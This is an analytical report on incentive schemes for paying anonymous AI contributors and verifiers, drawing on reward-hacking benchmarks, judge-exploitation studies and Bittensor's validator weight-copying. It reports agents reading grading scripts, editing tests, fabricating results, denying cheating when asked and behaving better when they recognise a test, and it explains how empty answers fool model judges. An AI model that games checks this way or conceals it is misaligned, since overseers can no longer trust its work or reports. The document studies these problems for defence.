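The measured result triples while the patch loses a seventh of its value. The best bonus, after accounting for the contributor's costs, is the value of an hour on tests minus half the value of an hour on maintainability. If an hour on maintainability is worth at least twice as much as an hour on tests, the requester should pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why employers may pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output.

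A flat fee is less useful in a token market because it relies on contributors doing some good work without a bonus. An anonymous contributor unwilling to do that would take the fee and submit fake work.

Agents can also raise a score without doing any useful work. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of this behaviour in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. An agent can add features that tend to score well, such as length or flattery; fabricate the reasoning behind an answer; exploit a judge's blind spots; or tamper with the tests and logs. They argue that any checker gives the same score to many different behaviours, so strong optimization pushes an agent towards whichever is easiest.

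### How often agents game tests

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as searching logs, rebuilding damaged files and speeding up programs. As in many public benchmarks, the workspace also held material the agent could misuse, including grading scripts. Thaman counted a run as an exploit if the records showed, for example, that the agent had read the grader's files, altered the measurement or invented an intermediate result. Each job also had a harder version with the same opportunities to cheat.

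| Model | Exploits, standard version | Exploits, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models when the honest solution took more work. Successful honest runs needed a median of 23 tool calls in the harder version and 12 in the standard one. When agents had to complete several steps in sequence, exploits also rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the grader checked against data the agent couldn't see.

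DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but R1-Zero was trained further only through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The comparison suggests that such training encourages gaming, although the two models' training also differed in other ways. Each model was tested on only ten instances of each of four kinds of job, so small differences between models mean little.

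In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming problems so that they contradicted the written specification, and told agents to follow the specification. An agent could then pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered problems in large software projects, but only 2.9% of those that involved a single short program. In a second set of large-project problems, where the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

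Newer models vary even more. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios in December 2026. The rate of gaming was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A Ukrainian news report on the same test, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

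An agent that rarely cheats on one test may cheat often on another. In *HoneyBench*, an unfinished benchmark that peralice (2026) describes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. In one environment designed to tempt agents, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This result comes from a few days' work on a single environment, but if the effect is general, a requester who tries out a verifier or contributor in a recognisable test will overestimate its honesty.

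Undetected gaming can also make a score almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a human would take. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable. Asking agents whether they cheated does not reliably expose gaming either. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

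METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to make a scorer mark tasks as passed, and that many of the agents were confident the tasks were impossible.

Nobody in these tests earned tokens, so rates could be much higher in a market where operators keep whatever earns the most.

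### Empty answers that model judges accept

A model judge can assess things that tests miss, such as readability, but some judges approve answers with no content. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), a dummy contributor gave the same one-word reply to every question. Llama-2 70B marked a significant number of these replies as correct, although it agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) also tested replies that were the same for every question. Those written only to persuade the judge to choose them won less than 1% of comparisons, but others won at high rates.

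Newer judges still had this weakness a year later. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted replies consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B accepted a stock opening phrase with no answer after it up to 60–90% of the time. Judges that the researchers had trained against such replies resisted them.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven judges on 14 kinds of empty answer to 471 mathematics problems, and gave the judges a reference solution to each problem. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepted essentially only one kind. xVerify, a small model built for judging answers, accepted no kind on more than 0.4% of problems, but R1-Distill-Verifier, another specialised judge, accepted two kinds on more than 60%.

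Lyu and colleagues then trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, using a judge's approval as its only reward. The model almost never produced empty answers on its own (19 times in about 175,000 attempts), so in most runs the researchers first mixed some into its training examples. Whether the model learned to rely on an empty answer depended on how often it tried that answer and how often the judge accepted it. Lyu and colleagues call the product of these two rates *exposure*.

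For example, each training step used 256 attempts. If the model tried one empty answer 2% of the time and the judge accepted it 60% of the time, that answer would earn about 3.1 rewards per step. An answer that the model tried 0.5% of the time and the judge accepted 90% of the time would earn about 1.2. The first answer would probably take over sooner, even though the judge rejected it at a higher rate.

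The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first empty answer to take over was the one with the highest exposure, but in six of them the judge accepted another empty answer more often. A requester who tests only the judge will therefore often fix the wrong flaw first.

All 12 cases involved hard problems. The training method compares each attempt with seven others at the same problem and gives more weight to a success when the others fail. Its formula gives an accepted answer a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only success among the eight, and about 0.5 if six succeed. On hard problems an accepted empty answer is often the only success, so the model learns more from it. Thaman's agents also cheated more on harder jobs, although that test involved no training.

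A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the model in training would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But on hard problems, the model in training exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one of three.

Newer and specialised judges are therefore much better at rejecting empty text, but convincing text can still mislead them. Xu and colleagues raised judges' scores by rewriting texts without adding information. Qiu and colleagues found that the judges they tested did worse than guessing against much larger deceptive models.

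### What the defences bought

Several experiments measured how much a defence reduced gaming and whether it harmed honest work.

| Defence | Study | Gaming without it | Gaming with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction to stop and report faulty tests (GPT-5, short programs) | Zhong and colleagues | 92% | 1% | No significant change |
| Option to hand the task to a human (GPT-5, large projects) | Zhong and colleagues | 54% | 9% | Small loss |
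| Same option (o3, large projects) | Zhong and colleagues | 49% | 12% | Small loss |
| One submission instead of several (average of all models, large projects) | Zhong and colleagues | 38% | 33% | Success falls from 83% to 80% |
| Protected grading files, stricter formats and checks at each step (average of 13 models) | Thaman | 6.5% | 0.8% | No significant change |

In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary problems. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved honest performance. This worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it could not stop agents from writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

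Thaman's protections added little overhead and left honest success at about 83%. The table gives an average of 6.5%, but the listed rates for the 13 models average 4.6%, so the table's average probably covers a different mix of runs. Thaman warns that the protections stop only the exploits that current models use, and that better models may find others. When Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one kind of empty answer, the model exploited another kind in all four.

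Instructions are even easier to add, but their effect varies by model. The strict instruction that reduced GPT-5's gaming rate to 1% left o3's at 33%. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, which fell to 20.0% with an instruction not to game them. On impossible computer-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6% with such an instruction. In an open market, the contributor's operator also writes most of the prompt and can leave the instruction out.

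Letting an agent hand over a task is more promising, because it gives the agent an alternative to cheating or failing. A token scheme would have to pay for correct reports that a task is impossible, since an agent that stopped work would otherwise earn nothing. Someone would also have to check those reports, or agents would collect the payment by declaring difficult tasks impossible.

A second model can also read the record of the work and look for cheating. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short programs but only 42–65% on large projects. In the patch example, catching 42% would be just enough to make honest work more profitable than gaming. An honest contributor nets 60 tokens, while one who games the tests at no cost and forfeits the payment when caught averages 58. If the monitor also rejects 5% of honest patches, honest work averages only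 55 tokens, and gaming becomes more profitable.

Impossible tasks require a deposit even if the monitor never rejects honest work. An honest contributor earns nothing on them, so any chance of passing makes cheating worthwhile unless the contributor can lose something. The deposit has to be at least 138 tokens if the chance of detection is 42%, and at least 54 if it is 65%.

Requiring several judges to approve an answer helps against empty answers even if the judges make similar mistakes, because together they cannot accept empty answers more often than the strictest judge does alone. Adding xVerify to R1-Distill-Verifier would therefore bring the acceptance rate for every tested kind of empty answer to 0.4% or less. But the pair would also reject every good answer that either judge rejects. The benefit is smaller for plausible mistakes, which the two judges in Sun and colleagues' test mostly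 shared. Lyu and colleagues trained against one judge at a time, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to fool two at once.

Human review of a random sample can show how much an automated detector misses, but only if the sample is large enough. Thaman checked 50 runs that the detector had flagged and 50 that it had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. The true share of exploits among unflagged runs could still be almost 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), about as high as the average rate that the detector reported. To bring that limit below 1%, a reviewer would have to check about 300 unflagged runs and find no exploits.

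A scheme can also hold the payment and a deposit until later evidence arrives, for example until people have used the patch for a month. None of these experiments tested such a delay, but the deterrence formula for random checks applies. Suppose users expose 10% of gamed patches within the month, and 2% of honest patches also fail in ways that look the same. Deterring a contributor who would save 40 tokens by gaming the checker then requires a deposit of 400 tokens, and an honest contributor loses an average of 10 tokens per patch.

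### Tests that reject correct work

Stricter tests can also fail honest contributors. Developers long compared models using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one.

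They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of these cases. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The audit covered problems on which a strong model had struggled, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But the audit found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. Suppose the 500 problems were paid jobs on the terms of the patch example, and the tests for those 82 rejected every correct patch. A contributor who always wrote correct patches would earn an average of about 44 tokens per job instead of 60. If the scheme also took a 300-token deposit after each rejection, the same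 contributor would lose about 6 tokens per job.

Faulty tests can also reward memorization. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Models trained on a problem were more likely to pass, because their training data contained details missing from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a detail that the description left out, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included that detail from the software's release notes.

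This makes hidden tests harder to use. They prevent agents from tailoring code to the test, but they also prevent an honest agent from seeing that the test expects a particular name. An agent that remembers the original fix may already know that name. Similarly, if planted errors come from public projects, a verifier might recognise them without checking anything. OpenAI recommends writing new problems privately, and says that finding the faults in SWE-bench Verified took several large rounds of human review.

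## Observation of Bittensor: validators who copy one another

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for AI work with newly issued tokens. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) describes 128 *subnets*, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as writing text or generating images. Each subnet has up to 256 participants. Miners (the contributors) do the work and validators (the verifiers) score it. The network gives 41% of a subnet's tokens to its miners, 41% to its validators and 18% to its owner, who sets the task and the scoring rules.

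In March 2026, the network issued about $1.2 million worth of TAO, its main currency, every day. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* puts the network's revenue from customers at a little over $17 million a year in spring 2026, so the new tokens were worth more than 20 times as much. Validators' scores therefore matter much more to most miners than customers' purchases do.

### How Yuma Consensus turns scores into pay

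A validator's influence depends on its stake, which includes tokens that other holders have delegated to it in return for a share of its earnings. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the subnet's miners. In the following example, three validators score two miners.

| Validator | Stake | Score for miner X | Score for miner Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
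| C | 25% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The payment rule is called Yuma Consensus. As Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains, it works in four steps.

1. *Median.* A miner's consensus score is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support. Only C, with 25% of the stake, gives miner X as much as 0.9. A and C together hold 65% and both give it at least 0.6, so the consensus for X is 0.6. The consensus for Y is 0.4.
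2. *Clipping.* The rule cuts every score above the consensus down to the consensus. C's 0.9 for X becomes 0.6, and B's 0.5 for Y becomes 0.4. Scores below the consensus stay as they are.
3. *Miners' pay.* The rule multiplies each remaining score by the validator's stake and adds up the results. Miner X gets 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.565, and miner Y gets 0.325. X therefore receives 63.5% of the miners' tokens (0.565/0.89) and Y receives 36.5%.
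4. *Validators' pay.* Each validator has a *bond* with each miner, equal to the validator's share of that miner's total. A contributed 0.24 of X's 0.565, so its bond with X is 42.5%. Its bond with Y is 49.2%. A's *dividend* is the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by the miner's share of pay: 0.425 × 63.5% + 0.492 × 36.5%, or 44.9% of the validators' tokens. B gets 35.4% and C gets 19.7%.

Bonds are moving averages, so these figures apply once the scores have been stable for a while. They also assume the default penalty, under which a validator gets no credit for the part of a score that the rule clips. A validator's pay is then proportional to its stake multiplied by its *validator trust*, which is the total of its scores after clipping. Trust is 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.7 for C, so C earns 30% less than A per token staked.

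The rule is meant to stop validators from inflating the scores of their own miners. Suppose C secretly owns miner X and would honestly have scored the two miners 0.6 and 0.4. Inflating X's score raises X's share of the miners' tokens from 58.5% to 63.5% but lowers C's share of the validators' tokens from 25.9% to 19.7%. The two pools are the same size, so C loses slightly overall.

This protection requires honest validators to hold a majority of the stake, and even a majority may not be enough. A longer technical account, also titled *Yuma Consensus*, reports Bittensor's own simulations of attacks. In these simulations, a group with 40% of the stake whose miners do 30% of the useful work can gain a majority of the stake over time when honest validators' scores vary widely.

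### Why copying can pay better than scoring

Validator trust measures how closely a validator matches the median, whether or not the median is right. If miner X deserved 0.9, C would be the most accurate validator in the example but the worst paid.

When scores are public, matching the median takes no work. Suppose a fourth validator with a tiny stake looks up the consensus and submits 0.6 and 0.4. The rule clips neither score, so the validator's trust is 1.0. Per token staked, it earns as much as A, 11% more than B and 43% more than C, and it spends nothing on testing the miners.

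*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the Opentensor Foundation, which developed the network, reports that some validators were copying other validators' weights (Bittensor's term for scores). According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide updated in August 2026, many large copiers calculated the stake-weighted median themselves and earned more per token than any single honest validator. Neither source gives the number of copiers. But Bittensor's developers had little reason to exaggerate a flaw in their own network, so their account is good evidence that copying was a real problem.

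Besides making pay unfair, copying weakens the evaluation of miners. If most validators copy, a few honest ones do all the evaluation, and the apparent agreement of the rest adds no information. Bad miners can then keep their income for longer, and good new miners take longer to get noticed.

Copying is difficult to punish directly. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* tries to define a copier as a validator whose scores follow another's after a delay, but two validators' scores can each resemble the other's earlier scores. An honest validator with a slow connection might also always seem to follow the rest. The paper therefore proposes hiding the scores instead of looking for copiers.

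### Sealing the scores

The 2024 proposal uses commit-reveal, in which validators submit their scores sealed and open them later.

1. A validator calculates its scores, adds a random number, and publishes a hash of the two before a deadline.
2. The scores stay hidden for a fixed period.
3. The validator publishes the scores and the random number. The blockchain checks that they match the hash and then uses the scores to calculate pay.
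4. If the validator reveals nothing, its previous scores remain in force.

Without the random number, a validator that submitted the same scores twice would publish the same hash twice. A copier could keep a list of old hashes and recognise the scores when a hash reappeared.

In early versions, validators carried out step 3 themselves, which created a loophole. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that validators could wait for the others to reveal their scores, then keep their own hidden if revealing them would lower their trust. The newer version encrypts the scores until a set time, when a separate network called Drand publishes the key and the blockchain decrypts them automatically. However, Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled*, a reference page for subnet owners, still lists a hash with a manual reveal as an accepted alternative, so the loophole may still be open to validators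 who choose that method.

Sealing is now on by default for new subnets and hides scores for one scoring round, about 72 minutes. Owners can choose a longer period, but Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period* notes that pay then depends on older scores. A long delay can also hurt new miners. The network protects them from removal for a limited time, so a miner could lose its place before its first scores count unless the owner extends that protection.

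Even with sealing, a validator can still submit the last consensus it saw. That consensus is now older, so copying becomes less profitable only if the miners' quality has changed since. The proof in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* uses an extreme case in which all honest validators observe the same result, and a coin toss decides that result in every round. Old scores are then wrong half the time, and copying pays less than honest scoring if the average loss from these errors is larger than the cost of doing the work. The proof covers only one round of pay, and few kinds of AI work change that quickly.

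### How much a delay costs a copier

The working paper also tested sealing under more realistic conditions, using actual stakes and scores from 30 subnets in May 2024. It added to each subnet an imaginary validator that held 5% of the stake and always submitted the latest consensus it could see. It then compared the copier's dividend per token with the median validator's, for delays of up to about a day.

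If a copier's return is below the median, holders who have delegated tokens to it would earn more by moving them to an honest validator. Below 82% of the median, the copier itself would earn more if it stopped validating and delegated its own tokens, because validators charge delegators a commission of 18% by default.

| Shortest delay that pushed the copier below the median | Subnets |
|---|---|
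| 1 round (1.2 hours) | 5 |
| 3 to 5 rounds (3.6 to 6 hours) | 3 |
| 7 to 9 rounds (8.4 to 10.8 hours) | 6 |
| 11 to 13 rounds (13.2 to 15.6 hours) | 4 |
| 19 rounds (22.8 hours) | 2 |
| None of the tested delays | 10 |

A long enough delay therefore pushed the copier's return below the median on 20 of the 30 subnets. Today's default delay of one round would have been enough on only five. The copier's return stayed at or above 82% of the median on every subnet, so the paper concludes that copiers would probably remain.

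Copying can be attractive even when it earns less than the median dividend, because the copier avoids the cost of scoring miners. On five subnets with a long enough delay, the copier earned about 95% of the median dividend. An honest validator earning the median would keep less than the copier if it spent more than about 5% of its dividend on testing miners. Sealing would still make it harder for the copier to attract delegators, who look only at the dividend.

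The simulation is fairly weak evidence about the size of these effects because it covers less than two days (13,680 blocks of 12 seconds each) and assumes that the other validators don't react to the delay. Using the same data, Liu, Yu and Steeves found that a delay of about 18 hours lowered the copier's relative return by between 0% and 11%, depending on the subnet (*Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, Opentensor poster, October 2024).

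The August 2026 guide acknowledges that "nothing can prevent weight copying" if miners' rankings hardly change while the scores are hidden. Bittensor advises owners to design subnets in which miners have to keep improving. That may suit a contest to build the best model, but a customer who stores files wants the same reliable service every day, and copying is easiest on subnets that provide this kind of service. The verifier's dilemma is similar, since in both cases a validator has little reason to check the work when it already knows what it will find.

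### Rewarding validators who notice a change first

Liquid Alpha is Bittensor's second defence against copying. Bonds are moving averages, so a validator that raises a miner's score before the others do also builds up its bond earlier. Liquid Alpha is meant to increase this advantage by replacing the fixed speed at which all bonds adjust with a variable one.

*Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), another Opentensor working paper, tested this in a simulation where one miner's score jumps and a copier follows five rounds later. When the score jumped by 0.5, Liquid Alpha reduced the copier's share of the dividends in the fifth round from 0.0071 to 0.0053, about a quarter. The paper gives 33%, apparently by dividing the difference by the lower figure. When the score jumped by only 0.1, the reduction was 6%, and from the eighth round on Liquid Alpha helped the copier.

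The paper also applies the method to three days of real scores. It lists eight subnets where Liquid Alpha shortened the delay needed to make copying unprofitable, in two cases from 15 rounds to 7. It omits the subnets where neither remedy was enough to discourage copying and doesn't give their number.

The current version sets a separate speed for each bond between a validator and a miner. According to Bittensor's *liquid_alpha_enabled*, a bond moves faster the further the validator's score is from the consensus. At the default settings, a bond moves about 70% of the way to its new value each round if the score matches the consensus, and about 90% if the difference is as large as possible. The curve between these limits is almost flat near zero and steep in the middle, so a validator that scores a miner 0.3 above the consensus would get a speed of only about 72%. When dozens of miners share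 a total score of 1, most differences will be far smaller than 0.3, so validators who move first gain hardly any extra speed unless the owner changes the settings.

Liquid Alpha is also optional, and Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights/Liquid Alpha* lists it as off by default. It works only on subnets that use Yuma3, a newer way of calculating bonds and dividends. Bittensor says Yuma3 rewards validators who recognise promising miners early instead of following the crowd. However, an example in Bittensor's *yuma3_enabled* shows that a validator who disagrees with the majority can receive a smaller share of dividends under Yuma3 than under the older calculation. In the example, a validator with 20% of the stake divides its score equally between two miners, while another with 80% gives its whole score to one of them. Before any clipping, the smaller validator receives 20% of the dividends under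 the older calculation and 14.3% under Yuma3.

### The peer prediction proposal

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* recommends sealing scores for work whose quality becomes known later, such as weather forecasts. Images and summaries never get a correct answer to check against, so nothing would reveal a bad consensus among validators. Sealed scores would still be hard to copy in time, but the payment rule must also give validators a reason to examine the work and report what they find. The paper therefore turns to peer prediction, describing the forecast-scoring method of Miller and colleagues and the multi-task approach behind Correlated Agreement.

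Bittensor doesn't appear to have deployed either of them. Its guide to Yuma Consensus, updated in August 2026, still describes a median with clipping and bonds. Neither the guide nor the longer technical account includes peer prediction. A subnet's owner can choose how validators should test miners, but Yuma Consensus still turns the validators' scores into pay.

Peer prediction alone would not have stopped copying. A validator that could see and repeat a peer's report would always agree with that peer, and multi-task rules reward such agreement generously. Sealing would therefore still be necessary, and it would still fail when quality doesn't change. In the patch example, suppose a large panel of honest verifiers has already judged the same patches and its majority verdict is almost always right. The rule pays for accurate information even if somebody else collected it in an earlier round,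 so a verifier that copies the old verdict earns 0.108 units per patch when its peer is honest, compared with 0.0648 for one that does its own check with 80% accuracy.

Fresh tasks would remove this advantage, since there would be no old verdicts to copy. The working paper also mentions random tests that, like planted errors, use outputs of known quality. If kept secret, these tests could catch copiers even where miners' rankings never change, but the paper leaves them to future work.

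### Who controls the consensus

All of these defences assume that honest validators hold most of the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined how the stake was distributed, using 6.66 million daily records from 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets then active, covering March 2023 to 12 February 2025. Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, so they had a commercial interest in the comparison, but others can check their data because it comes from a public blockchain.

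On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. On most subnets, fewer than 2% of wallets together held a majority of the stake, or about five wallets in a full subnet of 256 participants. If their owners colluded, clipping would cut any higher scores given by other validators down to theirs.

The 90% figure is partly due to miners, who own most wallets but have little reason to hold much stake because it doesn't affect their scores. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66%. A validator's stake also includes delegated tokens, so these figures measure voting power rather than personal wealth. Delegators could withdraw their tokens from a validator if they noticed it cheating.

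Lui and Sun also calculated how closely rewards followed stake and performance.

| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that the network rewards stake more than quality. For validators, the strong link between rewards and stake is part of the design, because the formula multiplies trust by stake. The formula doesn't use miners' own stake, so their rewards and stake may be correlated because successful miners accumulate the tokens they earn.

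The evidence on quality is weaker than it looks, because the measures of performance are measures of agreement. For validators, the measure is validator trust, which a copier can maximize. For miners, it is *trust*, the share of a miner's total that remains after clipping. In the earlier example, miner X's stake-weighted total falls from 0.64 to 0.565, so its trust is 0.88. A miner that every validator scored at 0.01 would lose nothing to clipping, so its trust would be 1. Trust and reward would therefore probably correlate weakly even if the network paid good miners well and bad miners badly. Researchers would need an independent test of the miners' work to find out whether it does.

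Lui and Sun suggest ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile of wallets. In their simulation, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1% or 2% to about 20%. However, the simulation assumes that large holders don't split their stake over more wallets, although any such cap encourages them to.

### After the redesign of 2025

On 13 February 2025, the day after Lui and Sun's data end, Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators voted on each subnet's share. Now every subnet has its own token, which holders buy with TAO from an automated pool. At first, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on its token's price. Since November 2025, it has depended on the amount of TAO that holders move into the subnet, minus what they take out.

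The change replaced a vote among large validators with a market but kept the basic reward for agreement within each subnet, so validators still have a reason to copy. The simulations of copying all use data from May 2024, so they don't show how much a copier earns on the 128 subnets of 2026. Holdings also remain concentrated. Gaspar reports that the top 20 to 50 holders own most of the circulating tokens on many subnets. He is a strategist at the crypto firm FalconX and owns SubnetStats, which supplied some of the data. He discloses that he would benefit from greater interest in the network.

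A token's price is also a poor guide to the quality of a subnet's work. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, shows that buying a token raises its price by a fraction equal to about twice the amount spent divided by the TAO in the pool. Spending 1 TAO raises the price by 2% if the pool holds 100 TAO, but by only 0.02% if it holds 10,000. When participants reinvest newly issued tokens in their subnets, the token prices of small subnets therefore rise by a larger percentage, regardless of the quality of their work. Between February 2025 and March 2026, tokens of the smallest third of subnets outperformed those of the largest third by about 1% a day, before trading costs. After Bittensor halved the issue of TAO in December 2025, the gap fell from 1.17% to 0.51% a day, close to what the formula predicts.

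Miners now receive their pay in the subnet's own token, so the value of that pay depends on the subnet's owner as well as on the validators. In April 2026, the AI lab Covenant, which ran three of the 15 largest subnets, left the network and sold all its subnet tokens. Their prices fell by as much as 40% almost at once, which also reduced the value of tokens that miners had earned for work validators had already approved.

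The newest rule has also given subnets a reason not to pay miners. Miners often sell the tokens they earn, which counts as money leaving the subnet and reduces its share of new TAO. A subnet can avoid this by burning (destroying) the miners' tokens instead of paying them out. Gaspar cites data from 16 April 2026 showing that 67 of the 128 subnets burned at least 99% of their miners' rewards, while 20 burned none. On those 67 subnets, miners would have earned almost nothing from the network even if they had been scored honestly, and it is unclear how they cover their costs.

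## Observation of other paid schemes: training updates, token votes and open bounties

Bittensor's records show how closely validators agree, but not whether miners do good work. Subnet 3 offers better evidence because its miners jointly train language models whose quality researchers can test. Outside Bittensor, token holders settle disputed bets for the prediction market Polymarket, and software projects pay strangers for bug reports.

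### Paying for a fall in loss

Subnet 3 pays miners under a rule called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. In each round, every miner trains a copy of a shared language model to lower its *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. Each miner then submits an update, which is a set of proposed changes to the shared model, and a validator works out the miners' pay.

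1. *Loss score.* The validator applies a scaled-down version of an update to the model and measures the loss on a random sample of text before and after. If the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98, the score is 0.02. A harmful update gets a negative score.
2. *Assigned data.* Miners can see one another's updates, so they could copy them. The validator therefore assigns each miner some data that it must use in training. It records +1 if the update lowers the loss more on the assigned data than on random data, and −1 if it lowers it less. A copied update has no connection with the copier's assigned data, so its results should average about zero. An honest update that passes 80% of the time averages 0.6.
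3. *Ranking over time.* Loss scores vary widely between rounds, and the validator can't test every miner in each one. The order of the miners is more stable. The validator therefore treats each round as a match between the miners it tests and updates their ratings, using a system designed for multiplayer games.
4. *Payout.* The validator multiplies each miner's rating by its average from step 2, subtracts the lowest result of any miner, and squares the difference. Pay is proportional to these squares.

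The validator also runs checks that take less compute on more miners, to catch updates that are late, malformed or out of sync with the shared model. Each failure cuts the average from step 2 by a quarter, so five failures in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its original value.

Squaring is meant to discourage owners from splitting their computers among many accounts. If an account with ten processors scores 10 points above the lowest miner and an account with one processor scores 1 point above it, the large account gets 100 shares of the pay, while ten small ones get 10 in total. But squaring discourages splitting only if scores rise fast enough with computing power. Merging two equal accounts earns more only if the merged account's score above the minimum is over 41% higher than each had alone, and merging ten earns more only if that score more than triples. In a simulation by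 Lidin and colleagues, a miner that processed twice as much data earned a clearly higher rating, but that doesn't establish that real miners pass these thresholds.

The formula may even reward some extra accounts. Suppose three miners score 10, 6 and 5. The formula subtracts the lowest score, 5, and squares the results, so the second miner gets 1 share of 26, or 4% of the pay. If that miner registers a fourth account that scores 0, the formula subtracts 0 instead, and the miner gets 36 shares of 161, or 22%. An owner of two accounts could also train one update on both sets of assigned data and submit it twice with small changes. Both copies would probably pass the comparison in step 2. Neither of these theoretical weaknesses appears in the published reports on the live runs.

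### What the live training runs produced

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, paying real tokens to anyone who contributed. Validators tested five miners per round, and the model incorporated updates from the 15 miners with the highest scores. On three standard tests, it scored within half a percentage point of a model the researchers trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Its loss also fell faster in the first half of the run, which the researchers attribute to miners processing more data or tuning their settings. The comparison doesn't show that the open network used computing power efficiently, because nobody measured how much data the miners processed. They processed an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens of text, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

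Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may not identify every malicious miner, and that one destructive update could do damage before its sender's score falls. To limit such damage, the system scales all updates to the same size so that no miner can dominate a round. The run also relied heavily on one participant, the validator with the most stake, which alone supplied the list of selected miners.

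In March 2026, Covenant, the lab that left Bittensor a month later, reported a much larger training run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how miners trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. The next table compares the model's percentage of correct answers with those of K2 and LLaMA-2, which were trained in conventional data centres, and INTELLECT-1, a smaller model that approved participants trained over the internet.

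| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2 (70B) | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
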